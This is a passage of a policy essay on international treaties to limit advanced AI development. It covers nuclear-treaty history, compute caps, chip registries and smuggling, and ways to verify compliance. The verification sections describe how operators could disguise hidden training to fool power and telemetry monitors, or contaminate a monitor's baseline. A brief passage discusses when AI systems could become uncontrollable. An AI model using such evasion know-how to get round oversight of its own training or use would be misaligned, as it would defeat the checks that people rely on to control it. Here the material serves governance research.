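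The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would have given up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, information about the state of their research and the size of their uranium deposits, and that the United States wanted both before deciding whether to go ahead. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. All states would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own law, so the United States would have disarmed with almost no assurance that other states were complying.

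Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb, at a time when prominent people in the United States and Britain were calling for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that could have given the United States enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their country's existence.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Many American officials saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Baruch Plan won ten votes that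 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the other members understood the abstentions as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The diplomacy was also full of mistakes. Baruch rewrote the earlier plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. He then fought hardest over the veto, which hardly mattered because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war. Zaidi and Dafoe still doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

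An AI treaty could fail in the same way as the Baruch Plan. If China had to declare all its data centres while American companies kept training until inspections were running, Beijing would face the same order of steps that Baruch proposed to Moscow. Declaring the data centres would also give rivals a list of targets for sabotage. However, the United States and China are much closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. That makes it easier to design steps that both can take at the same time. The Baruch Plan is only one historical case, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and it is better evidence of the obstacles to a treaty than of its chances of success.

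### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, required much less of the strongest states. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them. The other members promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that such a treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

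The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record on the spread of weapons is mostly good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea built its bomb after announcing its withdrawal, and Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members. It is also hard to tell how much the treaty itself contributed, because West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes.

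The record on disarmament is poor. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing for more than fifteen years after the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The large cuts came later, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow and through decisions each took alone.

An AI treaty on this pattern would let the United States and China keep their frontier programmes and stop other states from starting their own. It would not limit the two programmes that cause most of the concern, but it would keep the number of capable states small, which in Barrett's model would make a later bargain between those two easier to sustain. Hatz describes one such proposal, NPT+, which would add rules on how states may use advanced AI and a way to share its benefits.

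AI differs from nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them in ways that affect whether states would join a treaty, so the comparison has limits. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The table combines the main differences raised in those works with the ones Zaidi and Dafoe list.

| | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fissile material is radioactive | Chips give off no telltale radiation |
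| Copying | Every bomb needs its own scarce material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it |
| Developers | Governments, in the early decades | Mostly private companies |
| Economic value | Unclear at first, later mainly electricity | Uses across most of the economy |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can surely retaliate | No obvious ceiling |
| Shared fear | Hiroshima showed the danger to everyone | Experts and governments disagree about the risk |

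Most of these differences make a treaty harder. Economic value raises *c*, the cost of restraint, and disagreement about the risk lowers the *b* that governments expect. The lack of a ceiling on military value worries me most. A nuclear power with enough submarines could stop building warheads without feeling unsafe, but it isn't clear that an AI power would ever reach a similar point. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if it isn't close, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

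### How well treaties work in general

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security.

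The researchers also compared treaty clauses and found that, outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion, showed any promise of making a treaty more effective. Two of them, Poirier and Hoffman, add in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is awkward for AI diplomacy, because the measures governments find easiest to accept, testing standards and incident reports, are forms of oversight and transparency.

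Two other patterns are more encouraging for a treaty between a few states. Agreements negotiated in small groups had larger effects, and Poirier found that groups of fewer than about five countries were favourable. This is close to what Barrett's model predicts, although Poirier and Hoffman suggest a different reason, that large conferences water down the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were also larger around the time of signing than after ratification, so the negotiation itself may change how governments behave.

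The study's average across many treaties does not show how well any one of them worked. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, and phased out the most harmful chemicals it covers. States also choose which treaties to sign, and a repressive government may sign a human rights convention for diplomatic credit, which makes the convention look harmful in the data. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses. A likely reason is that a country can withdraw trade concessions from a partner that cheats, even without such a clause. I take the study as strong evidence against relying on promises alone and weaker evidence about AI limits, which have no close precedent.

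### Washington, Beijing and the Senate

An American president can sign a treaty but needs two thirds of the senators present to approve it. If all hundred vote, 34 can block it, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and the New START arms treaty in 2010 by 71 to 26. In 1999 it rejected a ban on nuclear tests, which only 48 senators supported. An AI treaty that cost American companies money and admitted foreign inspectors would be harder to pass than any of these.

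The United States can join some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved the first Soviet-American limits on offensive missiles in 1972 by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make some agreements alone, and negotiators have weakened texts to allow this. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the drafters of the Paris climate agreement chose voluntary pledges with few legal duties because they expected the Senate to refuse anything stronger. The United States joined on the president's authority, and a later president withdrew. A rival deciding whether to halt its own AI programme would not be very reassured by a commitment that a later president could reverse.

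China's leadership faces no comparable hurdle at home, so its decision depends mainly on how the treaty would affect its position. Any cap on training compute would benefit some countries more than others. A cap at the level of the largest Chinese models would require American companies to use less compute than they do now, while one at the American level would let Chinese companies catch up if they could get the chips. Freezing each country at its current level would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would have the same complaint that Moscow had about the Baruch Plan in 1946.

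The obvious trade is for the United States to relax its chip controls while China accepts limits and inspection, but the chips would shorten the time China needed to break out of the treaty. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues more generally that side payments can settle how states divide the gains from cooperation but do very little to make the agreement enforceable.

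### Public opinion and sudden shocks

American voters are more cautious about AI than their government. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

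The wording of the questions limits what these answers show. Neither question was about accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or holding back while a rival might be cheating. It is also easy for respondents to support "rules" when they give up nothing they can see. The surveys suggest that a president who wanted a treaty would find a receptive public at the start, but they offer little evidence of how that public would respond to a campaign against it.

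A shock can move opinion a long way. Zaidi and Dafoe find that after Hiroshima, proposals that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within months. People had seen what the bomb could do and had just lived through a terrible war. New international institutions were already taking shape, and the scientists who had built the bomb organised to promote a detailed plan.

The chance to bring atomic weapons under international control was brief. Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, the Acheson–Lilienthal report came out the following March, and by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in such control. Much of the support had been shallow. Some senior officials backed control only while the Soviet Union seemed flexible, and the public was easily alarmed about espionage and secrecy. Anyone who hopes to use a similar moment for AI would need a workable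 treaty text before it arrives.

A shock can also push governments away from agreement. When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and talk of preventive war spread in Congress. The effect of an AI disaster would probably depend largely on whom people blamed. One that looked like an accident any laboratory could have had might help negotiators, as the Chernobyl accident did in 1986. One that Americans traced to a Chinese system, or the reverse, could easily speed up the race.

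### One body or several

Governments would also have to decide whether to put AI under one organisation or divide the work among several. Cihon and colleagues studied the history of other institutions and found arguments for each option.

A single strong body has more influence. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have sometimes avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO). A single body also costs less to take part in, which matters for poor countries that cannot send experts to every meeting. And it can prevent contradictory policies. The Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members took almost thirty years to agree on phasing them down. AI policies could conflict in a similar way if one organisation spread advanced capabilities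 to its members while another tried to limit those capabilities.

Large institutions are slow to build, however. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 countries. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to take especially long when a few states hold most of the technology and know far more about it than the others, which describes AI well. A central body can also be brittle, because companies need to capture only one institution, and a flawed one may survive for decades and block attempts to build a better one.

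A more basic dilemma is that strict rules deter countries from joining, so a treaty that every country can accept will be weak. Cihon and colleagues think a group just large enough to matter might avoid this by making several separate agreements instead of one comprehensive treaty. But powerful states can then choose the forum with the least demanding rules.

For AI, I think the tasks of coordination differ enough that it makes sense to divide them. Incident reporting becomes more useful with every country that joins and places little burden on them, so it suits a broad organisation. Limits on the largest training runs mostly concern a handful of states, and waiting for 190 governments to approve them would waste the advantage of having so few. Cihon and colleagues took no position on the details in 2020, but their warning against hastily setting up a badly designed central body still applies.

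### Rewards, sanctions and great powers

Restricting trade is the best-tested way to make countries join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol got countries to join by banning trade with non-members. When Russia said in the 1990s that it would miss the protocol's deadlines, other members hinted that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. The threat was believable because carrying it out would have helped the members who made it. Without trade barriers, factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Poorer members also received money to cover their costs, which made the penalties for staying out seem fairer.

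Such benefits can make joining worthwhile once enough other states have joined. In the earlier case of twenty states with *c* = 10 and *b* = 4, if each member also gains 0.5 from privileged trade with every other member, a state that joins when there are already *k* members gains 4 + 0.5*k* and gives up 10. Joining is worthwhile once the treaty has 13 members, and every remaining state then wants to join. The main difficulty is getting started, because joining is still a net loss when there are only a few members. A minimum-participation clause is one way to overcome this. *Earth stewardship* recounts that the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club of this kind, in which members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get.

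Access to chips would be a natural benefit of joining an AI treaty. Denying chips to a country outside the treaty directly slows the activity the treaty is meant to limit. In that respect the threat resembles the Montreal sanctions, and it should be fairly credible. But chips already delivered keep working for years, and a country that loses its supply will try hard to make its own. For China, chips would mainly be a reward for joining, since American controls already deny it the best ones.

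Broader sanctions also harm the countries that impose them. Barrett observes that small penalties are credible but large ones often are not, because larger penalties do more harm to the countries imposing them. This is a much bigger problem when the violation is a secret attempt to build superintelligence than when it is a late report.

Great powers are the hardest states to punish for breaking a treaty. If the United States broke an AI treaty, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory withhold chips and the machines that make them, but all four depend on American military protection. If China were sanctioned, it could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as its export rules already allow. Both countries would veto any Security Council action against them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around 300 billion dollars of its central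 bank's reserves, but Russia continued the war.

The remaining penalty is the one in the two-state version of Barrett's model, where if one side resumes, the other does too. It needs no court or vote, and it is credible because neither state would want to hold back alone. Barrett shows that two players can always sustain full cooperation this way if they are patient enough. For the United States and China, it would work only if the compliant state could restart before the violator was too far ahead to catch, and an intelligence explosion might leave too little time for that.

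## How limits on AI development would be set and checked

A government can respond only to violations it notices, so an AI treaty needs limits that outsiders can check. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a useful test case because it sets numerical limits and gives reasons for them. A treaty with a milder aim than halting work on superintelligence could set looser limits, but it would need many of the same inspections.

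### The limits in the draft

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft limits training compute instead. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025. They set the limit below the compute used to train existing models to leave a margin for better algorithms.

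A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could still forbid people to improve those models substantially.

Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would also learn from monitoring these runs whether models of a given size were becoming more capable, in which case the limits might have to be lowered.

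Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility. Chips would count as a group if they share a building, work on a task together, or have a connection between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second. Governments would have 120 days to compile the first register and would update it every 90 days. They would also announce every transfer of chips two weeks in advance. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified that it had been destroyed.

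The draft also restricts research on better training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. Progress in any of these areas could let a small, easily hidden group of chips do what only a large data centre can do now.

### What the limits would cost

Most people could keep using their current AI services but would not get more capable general-purpose ones. The largest Chinese models already far exceed the limit, so their developers could not train successors on the same scale. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

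A university department with 20 H100s would have to move them to a registered data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be a heavy burden, since customers of cloud companies already work this way. Showing unpublished code and private data to inspectors from two great powers would be a bigger burden, even though the inspectors could not take copies.

The limits would harm scientific research most. Researchers could not publish, fund or even teach prohibited methods, and many people who work on general-purpose AI would have to change fields. The restrictions on chipmaking would probably also slow progress in phones and ordinary computers, because factories make their chips with some of the same processes as AI chips. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when a private person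 discovered it, although atomic weapons, unlike AI, had few civilian users.

### What sixteen chips can do in a year

An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the draft uses for counting. Sixteen of them running for a year, or 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, at 40% of full speed deliver

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is a fifth of the amount the draft bans and twenty times the amount at which monitoring begins. The largest site that needs no registration would take five years to train a banned model from scratch, but it would cross the monitoring threshold in about 18 days. An owner who crossed it without asking for permission would be breaking the rules, but no inspector would be there to notice. In six months, the same site could reach the limit for retraining an existing model. The 16-chip rule therefore protects fairly well against large new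 models, but much less well against someone who improves an existing one.

Five such sites working together could reach the banned threshold in a year, so the draft counts linked chips as one group and restricts research on training distributed across sites.

Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% use, which cuts the time from five years to two. The table uses their assumptions and their rough judgement of how hard each site would be to find. It also shows a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in MacAskill's Intelsat plan.

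| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to police than a lower one, since only a site large enough for satellites to see could exceed it within a few years. It would also allow training runs far larger than China's largest. Negotiators could set a lower limit to keep models less capable, but they would have to accept far more intrusive inspection.

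### Finding the chips that already exist

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals for AI agreements. It finds that they focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones, although finding hidden ones is the first task to fail as agreements forbid smaller amounts of compute.

The research group Epoch AI says it has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house about 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments could do much better, because they can order owners to report their chips, demand sales records and send the police.

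Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which many ordinary buildings can supply. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register the largest sites on the first day and the smallest only in the second year, which conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline.

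Even if governments found 99.99% of the 20.2 million chips, that might not be enough, because about 2,000 would still be missing. A thousand H100s in one place could reach the ban's compute threshold in 12 days.

### Following new chips and the smuggling problem

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to a registered data centre. Any factory where inspectors could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, though inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

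Nobody tracks chips this closely yet. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). The destination was China, and Nvidia had long denied the smuggling, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

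Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, which build them into larger systems for data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company sees very little of what happens after the first sale. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, after failing to get permission to open certain boxes at one site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A supplier that is refused an inspection can do little except stop selling, but treaty inspectors would be in a stronger position because the other members could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

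Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records would place those chips in other countries or give no location for them. To encourage owners to declare their chips, the draft suggests that governments buy undeclared chips or let owners keep using them in monitored facilities.

The Chip Security Act, which may soon become American law, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Location tracking does not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries.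 This would matter less under a treaty, since inspectors would monitor the data centre regardless of who the customer was.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Under the draft, data centres could keep running existing models for their users but could not train large new ones. Training requires much more data to pass between chips than running a model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference by limiting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but an outside link just fast enough to carry text. It could answer users' questions but could not usefully join other groups in a large training run.

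Operators would also declare all the work their chips had done, and inspectors would rerun samples of it on computers that both sides trusted. If the declared work filled nearly all the available time, too little would remain for a secret training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 28 hours, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.6% of a year's computing to rule out a banned run.

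In 2026, researchers tested several ways to detect hidden training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the electric current a chip draws and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families the detector had not seen. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reached 98% using ordinary readings from the chips themselves. Both detectors did worse when operators disguised training in ways they had not learned to recognise, and in the telemetry study detection fell to 43% for one disguise.

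In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a GPU drew during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of cheating. On a single Nvidia H200 chip, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

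If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 1,100 an hour, so they would need to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson used a small model and did not test whether an operator could evade the monitor by adjusting the disguise. The first recording must be genuine, because an operator who contaminates it can stop the monitor from detecting disguised work without causing a visible fault.

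A device on the cable between a data centre and the outside world could provide separate evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would store a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic. The operator would later have to show that the declared work matched this record. Where no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require operators to switch the chips off.

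### Checking research

Inspectors cannot count ideas, so they would have to monitor the people who develop them. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to the forbidden areas. The leading AI companies employed around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential to frontier models.

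Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and paying them might also help. A bill that the US Senate passed in 2026 would give people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as they did from 1994 through a centre that found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists.

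Large secret projects would probably leak, but a project with a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might not. When Scher and colleagues wrote, existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much, but AI now does a growing share of that research at the leading companies. A secret project would therefore need fewer people and have fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would also have to check what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting training.

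### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that the whole system would not fail if one of them did.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their work | Early versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
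| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings show how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun samples | Early tests, with no shared trusted computers yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
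| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | In use for other treaties |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, but they do not know how well the three that rely on people would work. Suppose each layer independently has a 50% chance of catching a violation. The three that rely on people would together miss 12.5% of violations, and all six would miss about 1.6%. In the earlier example of a treaty between three powers, cheating for a decisive lead paid off once its chance of success passed 2%. On these numbers, the three layers that rely on people, which are nearly ready, would not deter such cheating, and all six together would barely deter it.

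The layers of verification may also fail together, because a team small and loyal enough to avoid whistleblowers could also evade interviewers and spies. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it does not cover the small sites that the draft agreement includes.

Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most technical methods need years of development, but they argue that greater access can often replace them. Inspectors and cameras could be in place inside data centres long before secure chips are available. Governments would have to decide whether to accept foreign inspectors or wait for the technology.

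### Secret sites, tampering and deleted models

The draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at military data centres and other sensitive sites. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the governing council agreeing. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

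Automated checks depend on devices that a government cannot secretly alter, even with years of access and an excellent laboratory. Current chips probably do not meet that standard. For instance, a chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that sufficiently secure features would take two to five years to develop. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, so Baker and colleagues want open designs that both sides can examine.

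Inspectors can watch a developer erase one copy of a model, but they cannot confirm that no other copies exist. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A treaty would therefore have to control the chips needed to run such a model rather than the model itself. The draft's limit on memory helps a little, because an unregistered group of chips could hold at most 1,280 gigabytes. That is too little for this model at full size, though a compressed version might fit.

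### The comparison with START

The START treaties show how much inspection two rivals can accept. The 1991 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged site diagrams, agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. They also shared the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, a distant precedent for sharing records of what chips have done. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The draft AI agreement would allow up to 20 surprise inspections in each country, plus permanent inspectors at data centres.

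A separate 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let nuclear inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories continuously for thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles that left, but they could not enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre would learn how much electricity it used but little about what it was computing.

The START inspectors could also miss a few missiles without serious consequences. A country that hid ten missiles beyond its permitted 1,600 would have gained almost nothing, whereas a country that hid 1,000 chips out of 20 million could break the AI ban in under two weeks. AI inspectors would have to watch thousands of times as many objects and miss a far smaller share of them. Their task is easier in one respect. A missile can sit hidden and idle for years and still be a threat, but chips are useful only when they run, which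 takes electricity, cooling and staff that intelligence agencies can look for.

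## How much time partial control could gain

Limits on AI development can delay dangerous AI even if inspectors miss a few hidden sites or the treaty leaves out a few countries. The delay ends when someone the limits don't reach can build the forbidden system. How soon that happens depends largely on how fast the amount of compute needed to build it falls, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

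### Control of AI systems and control of development

The controllable period concerns the AI systems themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a separate window, which is open if major governments could still restrict AI development sufficiently once they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk.

Either period can end first. A company could build an uncontrollable system next year even though governments could have prevented it. Or chips and training methods could spread so widely that no government could stop a determined developer, while the best models could still be corrected. People would then stay in control only as long as every capable developer was careful.

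While the window for restraint is open, governments can lengthen the controllable period by stopping development before it produces the first uncontrollable system. After the window closes, they can only hope that developers stop voluntarily or learn to control stronger systems.

### A simple model

Suppose that training a dangerous system takes *D* operations today, and that the largest supply of compute outside the limits can deliver *U* operations in a year. Algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a factor *a* each year, so after *t* years it is *D*/*a*ᵗ. The limits fail when the requirement has fallen to *U*, which happens after

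*T* = ln(*D*/*U*)/ln(*a*) years.

Suppose *D* is 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 16 H100 chips can deliver about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so the requirement would have to fall 5,000-fold before the site became dangerous. If a state outside the agreement can deliver 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement would only have to fall tenfold. Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*a*) | Only small hidden sites escape (*U* = 2 × 10²³) | A state stays outside (*U* = 10²⁶) |
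|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 60-fold | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |

One capable state outside the agreement reduces the time gained more than all the small sites that inspectors miss. The rate of progress matters just as much. At the fastest estimated rate, even nearly complete control of the world's chips gains only about two years.

If restrictions slowed research enough to cut *a* from 3 to about 1.7, every period in the table would double, and the limits would hold against small sites for more than fifteen years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

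The value of *D* is a guess, since nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and it may well be too high. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a dangerous system, the figures for small sites fall to 5.7, 2.7 and 1.5 years, and the outside state can start at once.

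### Growth, new methods and existing models

*U* is fixed in the formula, but factories keep making chips. If the uncontrolled supply doubles every year, ln(*a*) becomes ln(2*a*), and the 7.8 years in the table shrink to 4.8. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so a long public negotiation could increase the supply that treaty enforcers later have to find.

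Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery during a halt could take almost two years off *T* with little warning. Better methods for training across scattered sites would instead raise *U* suddenly, because many small owners could then pool their chips.

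The formula also assumes that everyone trains from scratch. Someone who already has a capable model needs only enough compute to improve it, which may be a small fraction of *D*. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not prevent.

The estimates apply a leading company's *a* to a hidden group, which makes them too short. A hidden group's *a* would be lower, because compute alone does not supply data or skilled staff, and the group may not have the best methods, particularly if the leading developers have stopped publishing them.

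### Published estimates of delay

Scher and colleagues expected a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months, which was how far China lagged in 2025. They expected the next developer to catch up in perhaps two years if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere.

These estimates measure how far behind the followers are. A developer that is six months behind and keeps its pace will reach every later stage six months after the leader would have, so the pause delays a dangerous system by six months, however far off that system is. The two-year estimate is less certain because it concerns developers much further from the frontier, whose pace might change a lot once the two leaders stopped. They might attract money and staff from both countries, or they might slow down without new American and Chinese models to copy.

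A weaker form of restraint would let training continue but slow the growth of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such a slowdown, though one caused by budget limits rather than treaties. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes with a given reliability. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

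In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

growth rate of the time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute,

where *c* is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

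Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

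As a check, they compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The relation between compute and time horizon was close to what their model requires, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest language models. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

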